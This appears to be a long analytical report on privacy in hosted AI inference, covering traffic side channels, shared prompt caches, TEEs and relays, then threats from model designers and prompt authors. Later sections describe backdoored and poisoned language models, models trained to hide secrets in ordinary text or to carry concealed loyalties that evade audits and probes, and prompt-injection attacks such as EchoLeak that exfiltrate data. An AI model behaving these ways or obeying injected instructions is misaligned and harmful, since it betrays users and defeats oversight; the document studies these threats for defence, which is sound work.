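Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first reconstructed text from token lengths in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). They split the sequence of lengths at one-character tokens, which are almost always punctuation. One language model then predicted the first sentence from its token lengths, and a second predicted each later sentence from its lengths and the previous prediction. They trained both models on GPT-4's answers, whose stock openings made prediction easier. Services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, among others, exposed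 these lengths.

In a test on 10,000 answers, the attack identified the topic of the first sentence 54.5% of the time and reconstructed 28.9% of first sentences very closely. The paper's headline figures, 55% and 29%, cover only first sentences. For whole answers, the rates were 38% and 5.5%. The threshold for a correct topic was also generous. One guess that passed had replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns" in a sentence about alcohol.

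### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to identify people asking about one chosen subject, an easier task that suits mass surveillance. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted answers, and trained classifiers on packet sizes and the time between packets. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering phrasings for testing.

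A classifier that finds every target conversation without a false alarm would score 100% on their measure. Scores were above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. They also projected the results onto traffic with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. The projection suggests that, for the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

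That projection is less certain than it looks. When a classifier's projected precision is below 100%, it is often 10.5% or 2.3%, which is what a single false alarm among roughly 2,340 test conversations would produce. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 5,000, a test of that size would probably show no false alarms, yet the eavesdropper would get two for each target conversation in the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The attack could also be stronger than projected, because it improved with more training data and an eavesdropper can watch the same person for weeks.

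The newest large study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of inference but uses models on the researchers' own servers. The researchers sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models and identified the model from the traffic with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the answers' traffic, they identified which of six kinds of task the user had set 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, on prompts that were not in the classifier's training data. They recognised about 80% of the summarisation tasks, so an observer might well learn that the patient had asked for a summary, but not what was being summarised.

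Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents at work. Without using any features based on packet size or data volume, they could still tell from the traffic's timing which of ten kinds of task a team was doing in more than half of cases. Padding packets would therefore not be enough to hide the task. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an observer needs a position on the network path and classifiers trained for each provider, and gets only a probable answer.

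### What providers changed

Cloudflare began padding streamed answers in 2024, after the work on token lengths. After the disclosure of Whisper Leak, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure cloud in October. Microsoft (2025) describes OpenAI's fix as an extra field named "obfuscation" that holds random text of varying length. Azure copied it, and Mistral added a similar field. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

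| Defence | Who uses it | Attack score before and after, GPT-4o mini | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | OpenAI, Azure, Mistral, Cloudflare | 97.5% to 92.9% | More data per packet |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba batch tokens, probably for other reasons | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding dummy packets | No provider named | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

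McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because the defences worked poorly on it. Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical against Azure. That may be right, since even a modest loss of accuracy produces many false alarms when the topic is rare. However, the paper does not repeat its one-in-10,000 projection for padded traffic. Microsoft also suggests that worried users turn off streaming, which leaves an observer little more than the total length and the delay.

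Padding protects only the connection that carries it. If a health app's server receives a padded answer, strips the padding and streams the text on to the phone, the second connection exposes every token length. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied seven common arrangements and found full defences only in the model companies' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a medical test with ten possible topics, they identified the topic 73% of the time from GPT-4o's interface for developers, which groups tokens, and 92% of the time from a chatbot built on it. A TEE that encrypts answers directly for the phone avoids this problem, as long as the program inside it adds the padding.

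Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover whole conversations, including the prompts. Their attacker uses the same app as the victim and builds a collection of conversations with their traffic. The attacker looks up examples with traffic similar to the victim's, then has one language model write an answer that fits the observed lengths and a second model guess the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the app, compares the new traffic with the victim's and repeats the process. They report success in 95% of cases on average, but they count 50% similarity as success. Their medical prompts also followed a template, so the first examples retrieved already had a similarity score of 0.94 to the victim's prompt, whereas a letter in free prose would be much harder to recover.

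### Leaks from shared and accelerated serving

Providers speed up models with techniques that work better on some text than on others. In speculative decoding, a small model or a lookup drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. Predictable text then arrives several tokens at a time, while less predictable text arrives one token at a time, and an observer can use this pattern to help identify the answer.

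*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses packet sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user sent to a server more than 1,500 miles away. It succeeded 77.6% of the time when the model's output varied little between runs and 24% of the time at a more random setting, compared with 2% for guessing. In local tests where the attacker knew only reworded versions of the questions, accuracy was at most 40%. Padding each packet to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to the level of guessing but multiplied the data sent for the tokens by 230. Random padding of up to 48 bytes multiplied the data by only five to eight, but the attack still identified the question in 27% to 34% of cases on the most exposed system. The earlier *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) used only timing to infer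 the topic. When Wei and colleagues reproduced a timing attack on their own server, its accuracy was 14.4% because network delays blurred the signal.

A prompt cache shared by all customers can reveal one customer's prompts to another, even one with no access to the network path. The provider can store the attention keys and values that a model computes for one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the second reply starts sooner. A stranger can therefore send a guess at someone's prompt and learn from a fast reply that the guess was right.

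*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for fresh prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but it did this only for a model that converts text into numbers for search; its chat model shared the cache within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

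The audit proves that the caches were shared, but it doesn't show that anyone used them to steal a user's letter. An attacker would have to match the prompt from its first token, including the app's standing instructions. The tests used a match of 4,750 tokens, which is far longer than most letters. The risk is greatest for forms and templates, where the attacker knows all the text except a name or a diagnosis.

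A separate cache for each user removes this leak but loses the savings from sharing. *Mirage* (2026) tests a compromise that disguises cached replies as uncached ones. On a small model, honest users typically waited 476 milliseconds when every cached reply was delayed. When a limited number were let through quickly, the typical wait fell to 44 milliseconds, and the attack still did no better than guessing.

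### What changes inside a TEE

A TEE doesn't hide message lengths or streaming times, because packets leaving the machine look the same with or without one. It also doesn't separate users' caches, so the software inside has to. *OpenPcc* requires the server to erase each request's keys and values before it sends the answer. Attestation lets outsiders who have the source code check whether the program pads its answers or shares its cache.

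The machine's operator can also watch what happens in memory. Most models use all their weights for every token, but some serving software saves time by loading only the weights that matter for the current token, and that choice depends on the text. *SparSEEty* (2026) recovers prompt and answer tokens with high accuracy by observing which weights the software loads, without decrypting the memory, even in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. A provider can prevent this attack by loading all the weights for every token, but this makes answers slower.

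Messages between servers can also leak information. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) examines a system that pools data from many clients. In that system, message lengths and the times when a table grows in memory reveal information about individual contributions. The paper proposes adding random padding to the messages and randomising when the table grows. A model spread over many machines may need similar protections.

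### Who is asking

An observer who learns nothing about the text may still know who sent it. The network address points to a household or a hospital, the account has a name or an email address, and the payment is tied to a bank card. The time of a request can link it to other events, such as a clinic appointment an hour earlier.

A relay run by a separate company can keep the provider from learning which address a request came from. The phone encrypts the letter for the TEE and sends it to the relay, which forwards it under its own address. The relay's operator can see the patient's address but can't read the letter. Apple uses a third-party relay based on the Oblivious HTTP standard. *OpenPcc* notes that an attacker has to compromise both the relay and the server to connect a request to a user's address. As with secret sharing, the protection fails if the relay's operator and the provider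 pool what they know.

A login would reveal the identity that the relay hides, so the service also has to check that a user may make requests without learning which user it is. With blind signatures, the phone masks a random number, and the service signs the masked number after checking the account. The phone then removes the mask and later uses the signed number as an anonymous token. The service can verify its own signature but can't match the token to the login. Apple uses such credentials, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's Private AI Compute uses anonymous tokens along with third-party relays.

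NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Google's system, found timing side channels in the relay that might identify users. In general, if a message enters a quiet relay and another of the same size leaves a few milliseconds later, an observer of both sides can match them. Google rated the risk low because many people use the system at once, which creates noise. That argument is weaker when the relay is quiet or an attacker can hold back other people's traffic.

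Hiding the sender also makes it harder to steer one person's request to a compromised machine. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says the component assigning requests to servers gets no information that identifies the user, so it can't choose a compromised server for a particular person. The phone encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. If there were 1,000 servers and each request were encrypted for ten chosen at random, one compromised server could decrypt about 1% of requests. Apple also lets auditors check the assignments statistically, in case an attacker controls the assigning component.

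None of this removes a name from the text. The cardiology letter has the patient's name in its first lines, so an intruder inside the TEE would know whose letter it was without a network address.

Providers and designers include some of these leaks in their threat models and leave others out:

| Leak | Treatment in stated threat models |
|---|---|
| Message sizes and streaming times | Cohere lists side channels as a remaining risk; some encrypted systems permit this leakage or exclude it; the padding by OpenAI, Azure and Mistral is a fix to ordinary services |
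| Shared prompt caches | *OpenPcc* covers them by requiring erasure |
| Memory access patterns | Cohere's warning about side channels applies here too |
| Network address | Apple, Google and *OpenPcc* cover it with relays; the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design does not, by *OpenPcc*'s assessment |
| Account and payment | Apple and Google separate the login from the request; a service that bills each request to a named customer cannot |
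| Steering a chosen user's request | Apple covers it explicitly |

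## Why the guarantee does not cover the model designer or the prompt author

Suppose a provider closed all of these leaks, so that nobody could read the server's memory, every answer left in packets of one size, and a relay hid the patient's address. The patient would still read a summary that one company's model wrote under another company's instructions.

### The proof holds for any function

A language model is a function f that turns the letter x into a summary. Apart from the random choice among likely tokens, two other things determine the result. They are the weights w, which the model designer sets, and the standing instructions p, which the prompt author writes:

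summary = f(w, p, x)

A proof of privacy shows that someone without the letter could have forged everything the provider saw. The proof places no condition on the model f. If the designer substitutes a model g that omits the change of medicine from the summary, the server multiplies the patient's shares or ciphertexts by different weights. What the server sees is just as easy to forge, so the same proof holds with g in place of f. It also holds if g recommends a sponsor's drug or hides the diagnosis in the wording of the summary.

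A better protocol wouldn't help. Cryptographers consider a protocol secure if it does as well as an imaginary helper who receives the letter, computes the agreed function, returns the result and tells nobody anything else. If the agreed function is g, even that helper returns a summary with the medicine missing. Methods for checking which model ran have the same limit, since they would only confirm that the provider had computed g correctly.

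A security definition that excluded harmful functions would have to specify what a fair and complete summary of a cardiology letter contains. That is a medical judgement, and a tax return would need a different one. The proofs are useful partly because they avoid such judgements, which lets a provider install new weights without a new proof.

Green drew a wider conclusion in June 2026, after Apple announced that its assistant would use private inference on Google's hardware. He thinks the technology probably keeps the provider out, but he considers the provider a very small part of the threat to users of an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages. He worries more about the people who design the model, decide its instructions or send it text. In his view, a helpful agent, an advertising tool and a government informant differ mostly in their prompting, and perhaps in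 some fine-tuning.

Green's claim concerns agents, and he finds the case for private inference convincing when a model only answers its user. His claim is also a judgement about where the risks lie, not a count of incidents. Providers account for much of the harm on record, even though they may be a small part of the problem in principle. The intruders that Dragos discovered in 2026 had broken into inference providers, whereas the best-studied models that leak their users' secrets are experiments that researchers built.

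### Shaping an answer and learning a secret

A model designer or a prompt author can always shape what the patient reads. A summary that omits the change of medicine can harm the patient who reads it on their own phone, even if no one else learns anything. The prompt author doesn't need to train a model. They could add one sentence instructing it to recommend a particular clinic whenever a letter mentions heart disease, then remove that sentence the next day.

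Learning what the letter contains is harder, because the designer needs a channel, which is something the model can influence and the designer or an accomplice can observe. If a model returns only text, and only the patient sees it, the designer learns nothing, however the model was trained. Such a model is much safer than one that sends search queries and tool calls to other companies, or safety alerts to the provider's staff.

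Even a text-only service can leak information through its traffic, because an observer can often count the tokens despite the server padding each packet. A designer could train a model to write summaries of 100 to 131 tokens and to choose the length according to the diagnosis. The count would then distinguish 32 groups of diagnoses, or five bits of information. The designer would need to see the traffic, as a company does when it serves its own model. Padding every answer to a standard length would prevent this leak.

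A simpler channel works only if the summary leaves the patient's phone. Suppose the patient deletes their name and posts the summary on a public forum to ask about the new medicine. It has 20 sentences, and in each one the model could have used either of two equivalent words, such as "start" or "begin". Each choice carries one bit, so 20 choices can distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, messages. A designer who knew the code could therefore use the wording to pick out one person among about a million and connect them with the diagnosis.

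*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) demonstrated a simpler version of this with classifiers, models that choose among labels. In the study, a user runs a classifier on private data and reveals only its output to a server. The server's operator has trained the classifier so that this output secretly encodes a second, sensitive attribute along with the one the user meant to reveal.

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to language models. They fine-tuned openly available models with eight billion parameters so that ordinary-looking answers carried a 32-bit secret from the prompt. In their scenario, the victim runs the model on its own computers, so no outside provider handles the prompt. The attacker gets the secret by reading text that the victim publishes or sends.

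The best model passed on new secrets without error 87% of the time when it had seen the rest of the prompt in training, and 56% of the time when it had not. The secrets also had clear labels. When a long text surrounded them, the share of correct bits dropped from 96% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. A diagnosis in the middle of a clinic's letter is closer to this harder case.

Readers who knew that some answers might carry secrets could tell whether a given answer did about 80% of the time. Odd spelling and capital letters gave some of the secrets away. A patient with no reason for suspicion would probably notice less. Meier and colleagues also found that rewording the text thoroughly before sharing it and training the model briefly on clean examples were both effective remedies. The patient could use a different company's model to reword the text, but rewording a medical summary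 could introduce errors.

### What a hash can establish

An attestation report can include hashes of the weights and the standing instructions as well as the program's measurement. What the patient gains depends on whether the originals are public too:

| Part of the service | Who sets it | With only a public hash | With the original public as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | Inference provider or model designer | Everyone can confirm they get the same version | Reviewers can read what the program does |
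| Weights | Model designer | Everyone can confirm they get the same model | Researchers can test and study the model but cannot read it like a program |
| Standing instructions | Prompt author | Everyone can confirm they get the same instructions | Anyone can read them, though their effect depends on the model |

A hash of the weights is useful even when the weights stay secret. With a public log of hashes, the designer can't secretly send one patient's letter to a special model. A hospital can also confirm that patients are using the model an auditor examined, not a later one with the same name.

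But a user can't tell from their hashes which of two models is honest and which is a copy that omits changes of medicine when it processes a letter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an audit that follows the user's data through the program and confirms that the program uses them only for inference. They treat this audit as optional, and note that without it the user has to trust the model's owner as well as the service provider. The audit would not catch the altered copy, because anything the weights do to the letter counts as inference.

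The design can also hide the weights from everyone except their owner. The hardware that prevents the model designer from reading the letter then also prevents anyone else from examining the model.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

An auditor might give the model thousands of letters and check the summaries. This would catch a model that often leaves out medicines, but might miss one with a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a hidden trigger. The trigger could be a phrase, a style of writing or one patient's name.

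Whether random testing finds the trigger depends largely on how often it appears. Suppose a model distorts its summaries of 1% of cardiology letters and the auditor can recognise a distorted summary. A test with 500 letters has a better than 99% chance of including at least one that the model distorts. If the model distorts only one in a million, the chance is about one in 2,000. A designer who targeted a single politician would therefore face little risk of discovery, unlike one who wanted to mislead patients in general.

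Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In one of their methods, which works for any classifier, the trainer adds a component that checks small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, for a valid digital signature and changes the decision if it finds one. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature. An auditor who can submit inputs but can't look inside the model would have to forge one to find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does.

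Anyone testing a hosted model with secret weights has the same limited view. The trigger still has to get into the prompt. A designer can't make the clinic put a secret signature in its letters, but an accomplice could send the patient a document that contains one.

The 2022 paper's other results are stronger but much narrower. They apply when the auditor has the weights and the training data, and the trainer follows the normal procedure but tampers with its random numbers. The proofs are for a method called random Fourier features and for networks with one hidden layer, not for the many-layered transformers behind today's language models. They also assume that the auditor has realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard, which for random Fourier features means a continuous version of learning with errors.

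*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further, describing backdoors in some deeper networks that are almost undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. The networks must begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a quite different one that gives nearly the same output. That is a serious flaw in a face-recognition system, but it wouldn't make a language model reveal a letter.

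The earlier construction based on learning with errors also has a weakness. Its backdoor is well hidden, but people without the key can manipulate the classifier at least as effectively as someone who has it. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this weakness and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out.

For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result against auditors who have the weights. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of cryptographic scrambling. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it is far from practical and that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in an ordinary language model would already have reason to ask what it was for. So none of these theorems shows that the designer of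 a standard transformer can hide a backdoor from everyone who has its weights.

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, using methods that need only query access to the model. A medical summary has no single correct answer, so it is hard to see how these methods would apply.

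### Poisoned training data

An honest designer may still release a model with a backdoor. Companies train language models on huge amounts of public text, and an outsider can poison that text by publishing documents that teach a model to react to a trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect, even though the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

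The backdoor in this experiment made the models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than leaking a diagnosis. In a separate test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The largest current models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, but the study shows that this may not be necessary.

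An outsider who can only poison the data has less power than the designer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers whose trigger affects training only through labels that mark whether each poisoned example should set off the backdoor. If those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn the same rule with the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded or failed together.

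The defender needs the weights and about as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A hospital that has never seen the backdoor activate has no such examples. More importantly, the proof doesn't cover a designer, who can write a secret key directly into the weights or choose the random numbers used in training.

### Open weights

If a designer publishes the weights, outsiders can do more than query the model. They can search it for backdoor triggers or train it further, which often weakens a crude backdoor.

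In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner lets the model generate text freely, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of raising no false alarms.

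The scanner works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a subtler backdoor, triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to Harry Potter. Comparing the suspect model with a second one made that text stand out as a clue, which sampling alone would probably have missed.

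*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. That score alone is nearly useless, because even two clean fine-tuned versions of the same model rank the tokens very similarly. The method therefore selects tokens that score unusually high compared with several clean versions. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

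The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, on models with fewer than half a billion parameters. It failed when an attacker who knew the test trained the model to pass it, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The method also needs a trusted base model to subtract. A health company that fine-tunes an open model can supply one, but there may be none when a designer has trained a model from scratch.

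Open weights help an auditor a great deal, especially against careless attackers and poisoned data, but they give much weaker assurance against a designer who knows the same research as the auditor.

### Published instructions

The prompt author is easier to check than the model designer, because standing instructions are ordinary text. If a health app published them and the TEE's attestation included their hash, a reviewer could read them and spot an instruction to recommend a particular clinic, and the patient's phone could confirm that the model had received the published text.

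The check has to cover everything that enters the prompt. Apps often fill a template with changing material, such as the date, the user's settings or passages from a database, and a hash of the template doesn't cover those additions. The phone or the TEE should add the instructions to the letter, because if the developer's server adds them to the unencrypted letter, the developer can read it.

A harmless-looking phrase in published instructions could also be the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. If the same company designed the model and wrote the instructions, reading them can't rule this out. If the prompt author is independent and the model is sound, publishing the instructions nearly eliminates the risk from the prompt author.

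### Independent evaluation and interpretability

Evaluators do better when they adapt their questions to what they find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one and submit ten guesses about its behaviour.

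Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent was told that there was something to find, which a hospital's auditor would not be. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might well do better. Narrower behaviour is harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served, whereas checks of the training data caught poisoned examples.

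That result is a reason to give evaluators access to the training data and records as well as the finished model. Few outsiders have this access, but a designer could grant it under a confidentiality agreement without publishing anything. The evaluator would need to record the hash of the weights, or the report might not apply to the model patients use.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle reveal behaviour that no test question triggers. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, tools that inspect or alter a model's internal values did worse than the best tools that only send prompts. An agent often got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

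Researchers have had more success when they know what they are looking for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German when a trigger appears. Features inside the models separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) found that statistics about a model's answers are little help in detecting hidden messages, because ordinary fine-tuning changes those statistics too. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal values, gave a clearer signal and recovered the secret up to 33% more accurately from the altered models than from the originals. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) then showed that an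 attacker can train a model to evade such probes, and that a specially designed set of test prompts restores detection.

These methods can find evidence of a backdoor, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model has none. They also require access to the model's internal values, so a designer that keeps its weights secret decides who may use the methods.

### A provider other than the designer

A patient could also choose a service in which one company designs the model and another runs it. The designer would then not see the traffic, so a code based on the length of the summary would not reach it unless the provider passed the information on. The designer would also find it harder to give one person a special model, because the provider would have to install it.

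Separating the designer from the operator doesn't change f, though. The independent provider would run a slanted model as faithfully as a fair one, and a message hidden in the summary would still reach the designer if the patient posted the text. In the scenario that Meier and colleagues studied, the secret leaks even though the designer and operator are completely separate.

Using models from two different designers gives better protection against a distorted answer. The patient's phone could send the letter to both models through private inference and compare the summaries. If only one summary mentions the change of medicine, the patient knows to reread the letter or ask the clinic. This doubles the computation and could miss a fault that both models learned from the same poisoned documents. It also works only for answers that a person can compare, which is easier for a one-page letter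 than for months of an assistant's decisions.

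## What an agent sends out, and who can instruct it

A summary of the cardiology letter goes only to the person who asked for it. But an agent that makes arrangements for someone has to contact other people and companies, and private inference stops protecting information once the agent sends it to them.

### Planning a dinner for six

Green illustrates this with an assistant that plans a business dinner for six. To find a date, the assistant reads the user's calendar and guests' messages about when they are in town. To choose a restaurant, it checks what everyone can eat and finds a message saying that one guest, Mike, is badly allergic to Sichuan pepper. The user's messages also reveal that Mike is having an affair. The assistant wasn't looking for that, but it can't tell which messages matter until it has processed them. Some assistants would read messages only when they have a task, while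 others would read them continuously and save useful facts in a "memory", which might end up holding both the allergy and the affair.

Suppose all of this reading happens under private inference and nothing leaks. The assistant still has to act on what it has read:

| Step | What the assistant reads | What it sends | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a date | Calendar and messages | Questions to guests whose plans are unclear | Guests learn that the user is planning something, and roughly when |
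| Find a restaurant | Messages, notes and the guests' locations | Search queries | The search operator learns the area, date and party size, and perhaps the allergy |
| Book a table | The chosen restaurant and time | A booking | The restaurant learns the user's name and phone number, and the allergy if the kitchen has to know |
| Invite the guests | Contacts | Calendar invitations and messages | Each guest learns the time and place, and usually who else is coming |

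All of this can happen when the system works as intended. A restaurant can't hold a table without knowing the time and the number of guests, and an ordinary search service can't answer a query it can't read. If the model runs under homomorphic encryption, the phone decrypts the model's output and sends any search query in it to the search service in readable form. If the model runs inside a TEE, a program there may send the query itself. The inference provider learns nothing in either case, but the search operator learns whatever the query contains.

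How much the assistant sends out depends on how it works. A cautious assistant could search for restaurants near the office with a table for six on Thursday, fetch their menus and check them for Sichuan pepper under private inference. The search operator would then learn nothing about Mike's health. A less cautious one could send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful model that isn't private, and ask it to choose a restaurant. Green considers this an efficient and fairly natural design, since one request to a better model replaces many small steps. Instructing the assistant to send only what the task requires would help, but somebody has to judge what that is. The affair, for example, might matter for the seating plan even though it is irrelevant to the menu.

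### When the search company also designs the agent

A search company earns much of its money from advertisements that match what people want. Private conversations contain many clues about this, but the company can't use conversations it can't read. An agent reads them, infers the user's preferences and turns these into search queries. If the search company also designs the agent, it receives the queries and decides how detailed they are.

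An agent that searches sends information out as part of its normal work, so a designer who wanted to learn what it had read could do so from its search queries, without hidden code. More detailed queries often give better results, so the company could defend each one as good service, and its engineers might well believe that.

A single restaurant search reveals little, but a year of an agent's searches for restaurants, doctors, flights and presents, all drawing on private messages, could reveal more about someone than the searches they would have typed themselves. Relays that hide the phone's network address help less than usual, because a query that names the guests or describes the occasion can itself identify the user.

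Green offers this as an argument about incentives and cites no company that has done it. He also says Google has looked after its search records well so far. The problem is easier to check for than a backdoor in a model's weights, because the queries are readable text. If the phone sends them, it can keep a log, and researchers can compare the details in each query with what the task needed. If a TEE sends them directly, users depend on the program inside to report them. A company could also run the search service inside a TEE so that its own staff couldn't read the queries, but the restaurant would still have to read the booking.

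### Instructions from strangers

An agent also reads text by people the user has never met, such as emails, invitations and restaurants' web pages. Some of that text may contain a prompt injection, an outsider's instruction that the model should treat as data but may obey instead. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

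*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the weakness comes from the way models receive text. The standing instructions, the user's request and everything the agent reads reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models can't reliably rank instructions by source. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command.

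Private inference doesn't affect whether an agent follows an attacker's instruction in a web page. The privacy proofs cover any input and any model, so they still hold when the input contains such an instruction. Under encrypted computation, the phone decrypts an output that tells it to forward the messages. In a TEE, the approved program processes the instruction like any other text, and attestation can confirm which software ran but not whose instructions the model followed.

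### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A model that only summarises the cardiology letter cannot communicate externally, so an injected instruction could spoil the summary but not send it to the attacker. The dinner assistant has all three because its job requires them.

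An agent's ability to communicate is easy to overlook. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending the employee one email with instructions that looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image link with confidential details in its web address. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, and the request sent those details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

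The attack could steal data even though Copilot couldn't send email by itself. It also got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of approved web domains. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that had used the flaw.

Microsoft nevertheless rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The same paper describes Shadowleak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might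 have recorded nothing. An agent that browses the web from inside a TEE could leak data in the same way.

By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 reported cases in commercial products, going back to April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had left by.

### How often injections succeed

Published attack success rates for 2026 models range from about 1% to above 90%, depending on the model and the test. Anthropic's system card reports tests using attacks from the security company Gray Swan. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

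| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan: known attacks, up to 15 tries | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan: known attacks, up to 15 tries | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan: known attacks, up to 15 tries | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan: adaptive attacks on coding agents | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts; at least one success in 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Gray Swan: the same attacks, with Anthropic's extra filters | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% of attempts; at least one success in 18 of 40 scenarios |
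| PromptArmor: office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
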